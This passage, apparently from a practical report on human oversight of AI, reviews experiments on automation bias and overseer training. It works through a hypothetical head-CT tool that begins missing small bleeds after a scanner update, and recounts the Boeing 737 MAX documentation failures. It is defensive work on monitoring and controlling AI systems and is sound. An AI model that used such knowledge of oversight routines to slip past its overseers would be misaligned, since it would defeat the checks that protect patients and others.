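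*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) studied this change of role in workshops with 12 people with grading experience. They worked in four groups of three, two made up of computer science students and two of psychology researchers. OpenAI's o4-mini model had graded answers to questions from each group's own field. Participants received a sample solution and two exercises with 41 answers each, and had 20 minutes to check the AI's grading. They then discussed what they had done and what support they needed. In a second session, they designed paper mock-ups of a better interface.

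Participants in every group began by regrading the answers and comparing their marks with the AI's. Checking every answer in 20 minutes would have left about 15 seconds for each. They later judged the approach inefficient, and some reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless. One participant knew the task was oversight but said the layout of the answers had prompted old grading habits.

After reflection, the groups preferred to check a selection of answers. They suggested checking unusual answers, answers given zero or full marks, and the answers of students who might fail because of an AI error. Some participants also favoured whatever was easiest or most fun to check, which is a poor way to find errors.

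Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions. Participants wanted to understand their role and responsibilities, understand the AI's abilities and decisions, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. One participant connected the first two, saying that the shift from grading to oversight would have been easier with more information about the system. Two groups' mock-ups removed the temptation to regrade by leaving out the accept or reject decision for each test, and one of these also separated finding errors from correcting them.

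The competence list should therefore include deciding what to check as a separate item. An objective might require the overseer to select 20 of 82 graded answers to check and justify the selection using the system's record of errors. That record matters because the participants expected the AI to do worse on extreme cases but could not confirm this. Overseers who rely on a plausible guess may check the wrong cases.

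The study was small, and its participants had little experience with AI grading and oversaw it only briefly. Its qualitative analysis cannot show which strategy catches the most errors or whether technical staff would have done better. Still, the computer science groups also began by regrading, which suggests that people with a technical background do not automatically know how to oversee AI.

It can make sense for an overseer to repeat the AI's task. A radiologist, for example, has to read the scan anyway, and that reading provides independent evidence for checking the tool. Repeating the task becomes a problem when the AI has taken it over and the employer has reduced the overseer's time accordingly.

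Technical staff are better able to find faults that appear only across many cases. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, a technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups and can stop the scoring system, but may not be able to tell whether a particular applicant deserved a low score. Teaching technical staff the domain is realistic if the judgement required is narrow, such as recognising a garbled transcript, but not if it takes years of medical training.

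Some overseers are neither domain professionals nor technicians. In the insulin example, a device automatically adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin, and the immediate overseer is usually the patient or sometimes a parent. They learn to read glucose trends, compare them with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating, and override or switch off the automation. Clinicians, safety engineers and data scientists look for longer-term faults. A short, precise list of competences makes this arrangement possible.

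A team can cover both individual cases and long-term patterns, but at every handover each person may assume that someone else has acted. In the air traffic example, Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibility between controllers and their supervisors as one way oversight may fail. It is safest to assign responsibility row by row. If the cue appears in a single case, the person who can judge that case should be responsible for the response. If it appears only in combined data, the responsible person should be someone who sees and can interpret those data. For most high-risk systems this will lead to a team, with a named person responsible for each action.

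### A worked example: small bleeds after a scanner update

Suppose a hospital uses a head-CT tool like the one described earlier, and an update to the scanner's software makes its images slightly smoother. The images look normal to the radiologists and the tool reports no fault, but it begins to miss small bleeds. This scenario is plausible because Gaube and colleagues list differences between scanners among the conditions that can make such a tool less accurate.

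The scanner produces 1,200 head CTs a month. Of these, 80 show large bleeds and 40 show small ones.

| Monthly figures | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Large bleeds flagged, out of 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Small bleeds flagged, out of 40 | 36 | 24 |
| Scans flagged without a bleed | 60 | 60 |
| Total flags | 172 | 160 |
| Bleeds the tool missed | 8 | 20 |

A manager who watches only the total number of flags would probably notice nothing, because the total falls by 12, about as much as it would typically vary by chance from month to month. Missed bleeds rise from 8 to 20, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But if 12 radiologists share the work, each sees on average fewer than two misses a month and has little reason to suspect a pattern.

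The hospital therefore splits the response between the radiologist who reads the scan and a senior radiologist who leads the CT service. The resulting row is long, so the table shows it vertically.

| Part of the row | Radiologist reading the scan | CT lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | A small bleed that the tool has not flagged | Notice of the scanner update, then a rise in logged misses |
| Time available | Minutes, before signing the report | Before the updated scanner returns to use, then at each weekly review |
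| Decision | Whether to report a bleed despite the missing flag | Whether to keep, restrict or suspend the tool |
| Permission | To override the tool in any case | To suspend the tool for this scanner without waiting for a committee |
| Domain knowledge | What small bleeds look like on the smoother images | How much harm a delayed diagnosis could do |
| This system's behaviour | A missing flag does not rule out a small bleed, and unflagged scans may wait longer | The tool depends on this scanner's images, and the supplier may not have tested it with the new software |
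| General AI knowledge | A change in the input can make a tool less accurate | The same, and how to tell a real change from chance variation |
| Intervention and escalation | Report the bleed and log the miss | Suspend the tool, warn the radiologists and notify the supplier |
| Objective | Given scans from the updated scanner and normal reading time, report small bleeds to the department's standard for unaided reading, and log every missed flag | Given the update notice and the error logs, make and carry out the correct decision within one working day |
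| Test | Read a set of scans that includes small, unflagged bleeds | Review two sets of logs, one with a real rise in misses and one with chance variation, and suspend the tool only for the first |

A scanner update gives the CT lead a first cue before any patient is at risk. When a nuclear plant modifies equipment that its operators use, the NRC expects it to check whether the change creates new tasks or alters existing ones. The hospital can apply the same rule to scanners, but only if someone realises that a scanner update also changes the AI tool's input, and the department that installs the update may not know that the tool exists.

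The second cue depends on radiologists finding the missed bleeds themselves, so the log could remain reassuringly short if they start to rely on the absence of a flag. The hospital could add a second reading of some unflagged scans, which would give the CT lead evidence that does not depend on the first reader.

Suppose everyone involved has taken a half-day course in "AI awareness". They learned how machine learning works, that AI makes mistakes, what automation bias is, and that accuracy can decline when data change. This covers much of the general AI knowledge in the table. But the radiologists did not learn where to log a missed flag, and the CT lead did not learn that the scanner update affects this tool or who may suspend it.

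A quiz at the end of the course would probably not reveal the gap, because someone could correctly define a change in input data without connecting it to the notice about the scanner. The NRC similarly says that equipment lessons covering only a system's purpose and general function cannot prepare someone to analyse a fault in it. The hospital could keep the course as an introduction, and the course may help to meet the separate duty on AI literacy. The hospital would still need to teach and test the rest of the row using its own scans, logs and controls.

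## Training overseers to catch the system's errors

A course may improve an overseer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones (sensitivity, or d′), or it may only make the overseer more likely to reject any output. To distinguish these effects, a study has to count both the wrong and the correct outputs that people reject.

The most promising methods let trainees see the system fail and practise on the kinds of cases where its advice most often misleads people. Explanations and warnings cost much less, but on their own they have had mixed results. Most of the experiments were small and many participants were students, so the findings are a better guide to which methods to try than to how much improvement to expect.

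### Explaining how the system works

An explanation can help when people distrust good advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an experiment in which 72 psychology students used a decision aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. The aid recommended the right direction in 28 of the 32 cases that needed a turn. In an earlier experiment, participants had followed only 71 per cent of a similar aid's recommendations, although it was right 87 per cent of the time. The new aid also took maritime rules of the road into account, and the instructions said so. Students followed it more often and steered more safely.

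The explanation may not account for all of the students' gains, because the aid had changed too and the researchers compared two separate experiments. The students also gained by following a mostly reliable aid more readily, which doesn't show that they became better at spotting its four wrong recommendations.

General lessons about AI have produced conflicting results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian final-year school students to read one of two texts. One was a general introduction to ChatGPT, and the other also explained how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, four of which were wrong. In the table, Cohen's d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

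| | Introduction only (17 students) | Full text (19 students) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong suggestions | 44.1% | 51.3% | d = 0.25, not significant |
| Rejected correct suggestions | 19.1% | 36.8% | d = 0.78, significant |

A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of about 0.7 for the students who read only the introduction and 0.4 for those who read the full text. The sample is too small to conclude that the text harmed their judgement, but there is no sign that it helped. Readers of the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, which matter most to an overseer.

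The text took only about four minutes to read, but other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. They also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), whose five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin also told readers when the AI would do worse, which gave them something specific to look for.

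Longer training that includes practice has changed behaviour more clearly. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. At the workshop, pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised judging prompts and answers and deciding whether to continue. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. For three of the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information.

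Pupils who had attended the workshop asked follow-up questions 59.2 per cent of the time after accepting one of these poor prompts, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others (d = 0.80). They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems, with 11.4 points out of 20 against 10.3. However, they were not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have taught pupils to act on their doubts more than to detect problems. That would still be useful to an overseer, who has to act on suspicious outputs. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start.

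A course's own questionnaire is a poor measure of its success. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes did not predict how well they did. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports an experiment in which people learned about language models by role-playing one. They scored higher on an AI-literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but the two groups rated their ability to recognise AI persuasion almost the same.

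### Doctors who had already taken an AI course

Doctors with 20 hours of AI training can still be misled by bad advice from an AI system. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course of that length. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of them, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

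Three doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

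These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the errors.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial tested the effect of wrong advice but couldn't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. Still, an employer can't take a certificate from a course like this as evidence that its holder will catch a plausible error.

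Help at the moment of decision can supplement training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Doctors in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark, along with a number and a traffic-light colour rating each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings from the judgements of three other language models. The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, but the confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or large. Overseers who use such ratings also need to learn when the ratings are likely to be wrong.

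### Warnings and the cost of general suspicion

Telling people to be sceptical can make them worse at the task. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online. Participants either sorted geometric shapes according to rules they had to work out or separated real photographs from AI-generated images. They worked alone in one session and with advice from a mock AI in another, and the advice became much less accurate for part of that session. Some participants received neutral instructions, while others were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. The sceptical instruction lowered performance, although the researchers had expected it to protect people from the bad advice.

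One possible reason is that a general warning does not tell people which outputs to doubt. The extra false alarms could add up at work. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. At the rejection rates of the students in Puppart and Aru's experiment who read only the introduction, the overseer would reject about 9 wrong outputs and 187 correct ones. At the rates of those who read the full text, the overseer would reject about 10 wrong outputs and 361 correct ones. These were school students solving puzzles, not professional overseers, but with any system that is usually right, even a modest rise in the false alarm rate can take up far more time than the extra catches justify.

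Changes to a system's interface can have a similar effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting AI advice that was correct 75 per cent of the time. Participants rejected about 39 per cent of the incorrect advice and 28 per cent of the correct advice. The interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

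Warnings don't always cause over-correction. Puppart and Aru cite a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which reminders to verify the AI's information reduced both kinds of mistake. Perhaps a warning works when people have a practical way to check the output. For the CT tool, "compare any bright region near a known calcification with the earlier scan" is therefore more useful than "beware of automation bias". To test whether even a specific warning causes over-correction, a trainer can include cases with calcifications beside real bleeds and count how many correct marks the trainees reject.

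### Letting trainees experience failures

The most direct evidence for failure exposure is older and comes from Dietrich Manzey's research group in Berlin. Its experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulation in which one person supervises a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests what to do. The person can check the aid by clicking to open gauges and graphs. The software records every click, so the researchers could measure how thoroughly people checked the aid as well as whether they caught its mistakes.

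Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested 24 people and exposed some of them to rare failures of an automated diagnostic aid during training. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses significantly more thoroughly, although the training did not remove complacency completely. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21 per cent of the 2008 participants, about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is too few to show reliably whether exposure to failures reduced the errors themselves.

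A companion experiment found a large effect on errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one. They told all the students that the aid could fail and asked them to cross-check it. Half of the students then trained with an aid that detected all ten faults. For the others, the aid missed two of the ten, and the experimenter gave feedback after each training unit to make sure they noticed. In the 100-minute test, the aid failed to report two faults and later misdiagnosed another.

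| Result in the test | Told about failures | Told and experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

The two groups differed by 62 percentage points on the first unreported fault, even though both had received the same warning. The difference disappeared by the second fault, probably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. An overseer can also learn this way at work, but the missed error may harm a patient or applicant.

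Feedback is an important part of the method because a failure that a trainee overlooks will look like another success unless someone points it out. The failures also need to stand out from the surrounding cases, which is easier if the trainer explains each one and shows the evidence that would have exposed it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, seems to contradict these results. Its summary concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. The two are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Exposing students to failures in the Berlin laboratory greatly reduced one kind of error, but 18 per cent of those students still overlooked the first unreported fault.

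Checking more is not always enough, either. About three-quarters of the students in the missed-fault experiment followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, and roughly a fifth of those students had opened all the information needed to prove it wrong. Manzey and colleagues identify three ways this kind of error can arise: people check too little, discount contradictory evidence they have seen, or look at the evidence without taking it in. A trainer who watches only whether the radiologist opens the earlier scan would miss the last two. Asking the radiologist to state what the earlier scan shows would help reveal them.

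These findings come from simulated aids whose faults had distinctive signs. In the later version of AutoCAMS, operators could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. An overseer judging a language model's diagnosis or an applicant's interview score may have no check that clear. The effect could therefore be much larger or smaller with modern AI, even if the basic lesson holds.

### Practising where the system is weak

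A more recent method selects practice cases from data about the system and the people who use it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, looked for groups of similar cases, which they call regions, where people rely on the AI too much or too little.

The method needs four facts about each case: the correct answer, the AI's answer, a person's answer without the AI, and whether people relied on the AI when they had the choice. An algorithm searches for regions in which a simple rule, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would improve on what people already do. For a region N, the improvement is:

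gain(N) = Σ [error under current reliance − error under the rule], summed over the cases in N

If each error counts as 1, the gain is the number of extra correct decisions. Suppose people currently judge 24 of 40 night-time images correctly but would get 32 right by following the AI. The rule "use the AI at night" then has a gain of 8. Telling people to ignore the AI in a region where it often errs has no gain if they err just as often.

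Each region becomes a short lesson:

1. The trainee makes a decision on one case from the region, with the AI's output on display.
2. The trainee learns whether the decision and the AI's output were correct.
3. The trainee sees a description of the region, the rule for it, the accuracy of people and the AI there, and more examples.

At the end, trainees repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this with online participants, 50 in each condition. One task was to decide whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light, and the other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Everyone who worked with the AI first saw a card that described it and gave its average accuracy. For the road images, the card also gave the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image.

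| Condition | Accuracy on road images | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Card and lessons on regions | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Card and live advice on when to use the AI | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Card, lessons and live advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Card and practice with feedback, without region descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |

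On the road images, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over the card alone, or roughly half a standard deviation. Trainees chose the AI's answer more often after the lessons (25.5 per cent of the time, up from 16.5), so the gain did not come from general suspicion of the AI. They also decided faster. People who had only read about the AI's weak spots did no better than people working alone.

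It is less clear from the study which part of the lessons helped. Practice with feedback but no descriptions raised accuracy to 80.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than the card alone. But the gap between 80.4 and 82.6 per cent is small, and with 50 people in each group it could easily be chance.

The lessons had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues give two possible reasons. There was a 20-point gap between people and the AI, and GPT-3.5's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, so people may already have known when to doubt it. The gap suggests that this training is of limited use when people know too little about a subject to answer correctly themselves, because learning when the AI is weak doesn't give them a better answer.

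Overseers therefore need domain knowledge first. In the breast-imaging simulation, which included 20 trainee doctors, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less automation bias among those with more clinical training (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small, and senior trainees may differ from junior ones in other ways.

Trainees also need to learn about the system from their feedback. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants received immediate feedback on their performance while an automated aid became more or less reliable. Their trust did not change to match the aid's reliability. Trainees can see from a running score that something went wrong, but they may not know whether the cause was the system, their own mistake or an unusually difficult case. The cause is easier to learn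 when lessons are built around a recognisable type of case.

### Rehearsing a takeover

Overseers who may have to suspend a system also need to practise working without it. Pilots have long practised emergencies in simulators, and Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use gives other industries a reason to do the same. For AI overseers, however, the case for rehearsing takeovers rests more on this tradition than on trials comparing people who rehearsed with people who did not.

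The need for training is likely to be greatest where the system does most of the work. In an experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues compared aids that only diagnosed a fault, those that also recommended actions, and those that carried out the actions once the person agreed. Difficulty returning to manual work appeared with the aids that carried out the actions.

Knowing how to take over does not ensure that people notice when they need to. All the students in the missed-fault experiment had practised identifying and managing faults by hand in an earlier four-hour session. Even so, most of those who had never seen the aid miss a fault overlooked the first one it missed. A useful rehearsal therefore starts before anyone announces a problem. The radiologist or CT lead has to notice that the tool is failing, decide whether to suspend it, operate the actual control and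 then keep the worklist moving without the tool's priorities.

### Whether training carries over to unfamiliar errors

The Berlin experiments give good reason to doubt that training on known failures prepares people for new ones. Experience of missed faults made students monitor the aid more closely during quiet periods but not check its diagnoses more thoroughly. They followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as students who had trained with a perfect aid. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment with the reverse pattern, in which experience of wrong diagnoses led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly but not to monitor the system more when the aid reported nothing.

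Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this narrow effect, because people who learn that one function is unreliable and continue to trust the others have a more accurate picture of the system than people who start to doubt everything. But the effect also limits transfer, so trainers have to cover each function separately. Overseers of the CT tool need to see a missed bleed, a false mark, a misleading probability and an urgent scan that the tool has left far down the worklist.

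Habits may transfer better than knowledge of particular faults. Pupils in Clerc and colleagues' workshop practised on subjects other than the science problems and still asked more follow-up questions two days later. An equivalent habit for an overseer would be to form an independent view, compare it with the system's output and investigate any conflict. The workshop evidence is encouraging but indirect, since it comes from teenagers using a chatbot for low-stakes schoolwork.

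The onboarding experiment does not settle whether training helps people catch types of failure they haven't practised, because participants practised and took the test on images from the same collection. An employer can run its own modest check by leaving one known type of failure out of the lessons and including it in the final exercise. If trainees catch the failures they have practised but miss the new one, they have learned only to recognise specific failures and need more practice in checking outputs against other evidence.

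### An outline course for a new overseer

The following outline is for radiologists who will oversee the head-CT tool. It assumes they can already read the scans and that the hospital has written learning objectives based on its own failure scenarios. The last column shows which parts have experimental support and which rest on expert advice or custom.

| Part | What the trainee does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
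| 1. Unaided reading | Reads a set of scans without the tool | **Custom**, with indirect evidence that domain skill protects against automation bias |
| 2. Short explanation | Learns what the tool uses, what its probability means and where it is weak | **Mixed evidence**; weak as a complete course |
| 3. Experience of failure | Works with the tool until it fails in each of its functions, then reviews the evidence that exposed each failure | **Evidence** from small laboratory experiments with older aids |
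| 4. Practice on selected cases | Judges scans where colleagues tend to trust the tool too much or too little, with feedback and a rule for each type | **Evidence** from one experiment with a clear gain and one with none |
| 5. A checking routine | Forms a view before seeing the output, compares the two and states what the other evidence shows | **Expert advice**, with indirect evidence from the workshop for pupils |
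| 6. An unfamiliar failure | Meets a type of error that the lessons left out | **Custom**, prompted by evidence that training transfers poorly |
| 7. Takeover | Overrides an output, logs it, suspends the tool and works without it | **Custom** from aviation and other high-risk industries |
| 8. Final exercise | Judges new scans, with separate scores for wrong outputs caught and correct outputs rejected | **Custom** as an exercise; the experiments show why both scores are necessary |

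Part 5 draws on *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review of AI in sepsis care. The review recommends an independent first assessment, structured checks for contradictions, simulation with deliberately wrong AI recommendations, and a pause when the AI conflicts with what clinicians find at the bedside. These recommendations are sensible, but the review does not test them as a course.

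The readings from part 1 show where radiologists do better or worse than the tool, so the hospital can use them to choose cases for part 4. A small department may not have enough data for an algorithm to find reliable regions. It can instead start with the failures in its competence list and add types of scan on which its staff often disagree with the tool.

Every set of practice cases should include correct outputs, some of which look suspicious, such as a correctly flagged bleed beside a calcification. Without these, a trainee who rejects everything near a calcification would get a perfect score. Trainers also have to include far more errors than the tool makes in practice, or trainees would wait days to see one. They should tell trainees that errors are overrepresented, and end with a longer session in which errors are rare. Otherwise trainees may arrive on the ward expecting one in five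 outputs to be wrong.

The experiments do not show how long the course should last or how soon people need to repeat it. The Berlin researchers tested their students on the same day they trained with the aid, and Clerc and colleagues tested theirs two days after the workshop. A hospital can set the initial length by performance, giving a radiologist who misses too many errors or rejects too many correct marks more practice on those cases. It can then seed errors in live work to check whether the skill lasts.

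If the hospital has only half a day, it should shorten the explanation and keep parts 3 and 4. Radiologists can read about neural networks later, but they should see the tool miss a bleed before they rely on it with a patient.

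## Writing down what the organisation knows

Even a well-trained radiologist will not remember every limit of the CT tool and cannot know what happened on the previous shift unless a colleague passes it on. Overseers work from six kinds of document.

| Document | What it is for | Who writes it | When the overseer needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Explaining the system's purpose, performance and operation | Developer | In training, and to settle questions |
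| Statement of limits | Showing on one page where the system is unreliable at this site | Deployer | Before working with the system |
| Runbook | Giving the steps for one fault or alert | Deployer, with the developer's help | During the fault |
| Escalation rules | Naming whom to call, who may suspend the system, and what to do if nobody answers | Deployer | When a decision exceeds the overseer's authority |
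| Handover note | Passing on open faults and temporary restrictions | Outgoing overseer | At the start of a shift |
| Intervention log | Recording what an overseer changed and why | Overseer, at the time | In later reviews |

The developer writes only the first of these, so a deployer that only files the supplier's manual still has most of the work to do.

### What Article 13 requires and what the deployer must add

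Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems with instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. Its starting dates, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page lists, are the same as those of Articles 14 and 26. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must contain at least:

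- (a) the provider's identity and contact details;
- (b) the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations;
- (c) any changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment;
- (d) the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output;
- (e) the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance, including software updates;
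- (f) where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

Point (b) matters most to an overseer. It covers the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. It also covers circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including when the system is misused in foreseeable ways. Providers must give input data specifications and performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", so a buyer who needs these should ask for them in the contract.

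The provider cannot describe a hospital it has never seen. The table shows what the hospital would add for its head-CT tool.

| The provider supplies | The hospital adds |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the provider's test scans | Accuracy on a sample of the hospital's own scans, separated by scanner and size of bleed |
| Specifications for input images | Which scanners meet them, what software each one runs, and who announces changes |
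| Conditions that mislead the tool, such as calcifications | Which of its patients often have those conditions |
| Oversight measures | Who carries them out, including at night and during holidays |
| A contact address | Who may call the supplier, and how to work while waiting for an answer |
| A way to store logs | Where radiologists record their reasons for overriding the tool |

Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to the provider's instructions, so local documents may be stricter than the manual but should not contradict it. If the hospital finds that an instruction does not work in practice, it should raise this with the supplier instead of writing an undisclosed workaround.

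### What the Boeing 737 MAX manuals left out

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when operators' documents omit an automatic function. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The omitted function on both aircraft, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional flight-control software, not AI.

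The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at a steep angle. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, found that MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On flight 610 that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could act again five seconds later.

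Neither the flight crew manuals nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. In discussions that began in March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving it out, and the US Federal Aviation Administration agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not expect to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered a failure. AirInsight quotes a US House committee's finding that Boeing requested the removal hours after winning approval for a redesign of MCAS. The redesign extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

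Boeing's safety assessment depended on assumptions about what pilots would do if MCAS activated wrongly. The table compares those assumptions with KNKT's findings and with flight data in the US NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019.

| Boeing assumed | On the Lion Air aircraft |
|---|---|
| Pilots would respond within 3 seconds | Flight 610's captain pulled back on the controls in under 2 seconds, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds |
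| Pilots would promptly trim away heavy control forces | The crews of flight 610 and the flight before it did not do so consistently |
| Pilots would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | The previous crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to reach it; flight 610's crew never did |
| Repeated activations would be no worse than one | MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the control force finally passed 100 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75 |

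The first row shows why a response time means little without a defined response. The captain reacted quickly to the heavy controls, but he did not know why they were heavy. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the controls, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out these warnings. Fortune (2020) reports, from the House investigation, that a Boeing test pilot had already taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in 2012.

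#### How regulators responded

The FAA's first remedy, in November 2018, was to order a revision of the flight manual. The revision described the effects of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to cut off the electric trim and leave it off.

The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months later. Flight data suggest that its crew did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already out of trim. According to KNKT's summary of the early Ethiopian findings, the crew could not get the manual trim to work. The switches were apparently back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

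When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to complete ground training and sessions in a full-flight simulator. The exercises included an MCAS activation, a runaway stabiliser and a false sensor reading at take-off. Boeing had also changed MCAS to compare both sensors. According to KNKT, one original purpose of MCAS was to make the MAX handle so much like earlier 737s that pilots would not need simulator training.

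#### How much the missing pages explain

KNKT lists the absence of guidance on MCAS as one of nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes KNKT investigator Nurcahyo Utomo as saying the crash would not have happened without all nine. If he is right, it makes little sense to assign documentation a percentage of the blame.

Using two sensors could have stopped the fault before it reached the pilots. A description of MCAS would, in KNKT's judgement, have improved their chances of coping with it. The design therefore explains why the crews faced the emergency, while the missing documentation helps to explain why they were slow to understand it. The Ethiopian crash supports this view, since it happened after the FAA had revised the manual.

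An AI provider could repeat Boeing's reasoning and leave a background function out of its documentation because users should never notice it. Article 13 requires providers to disclose "known or foreseeable" risks, but a provider can list only the failures it has looked for. A deployer should therefore ask what the system does automatically, what input each automatic action depends on, and what an overseer would see if that input were wrong.

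### Logs and handover notes

The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, and the crew had landed safely. Their captain had discussed a newly replaced sensor with an engineer before take-off, and KNKT believes this helped him identify the problem. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit also noticed that the aircraft was diving.

After landing, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a pressure warning light had come on. He did not mention the stall warning, which had lasted about 96 minutes, the runaway stabiliser, or that he had cut off the electric trim. He left out the stall warning because he thought the speed problem had caused it, so his entry recorded his theory of the fault rather than everything he had seen.

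The engineer worked on the faults recorded in the log, which did not point to the sensor, and released the aircraft. The cockpit recording of flight 610's preparations contains no discussion of the earlier problems. The previous captain had reported that the trim was running the wrong way, but he used the airline's separate safety-reporting system, outside office hours. The safety department acknowledged his report at about 8.30 a.m., about two hours after the crash.

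An intervention log should therefore separate what the overseer saw from what the overseer thinks caused it. These invented entries describe the same missed bleed.

| Field | Weak entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
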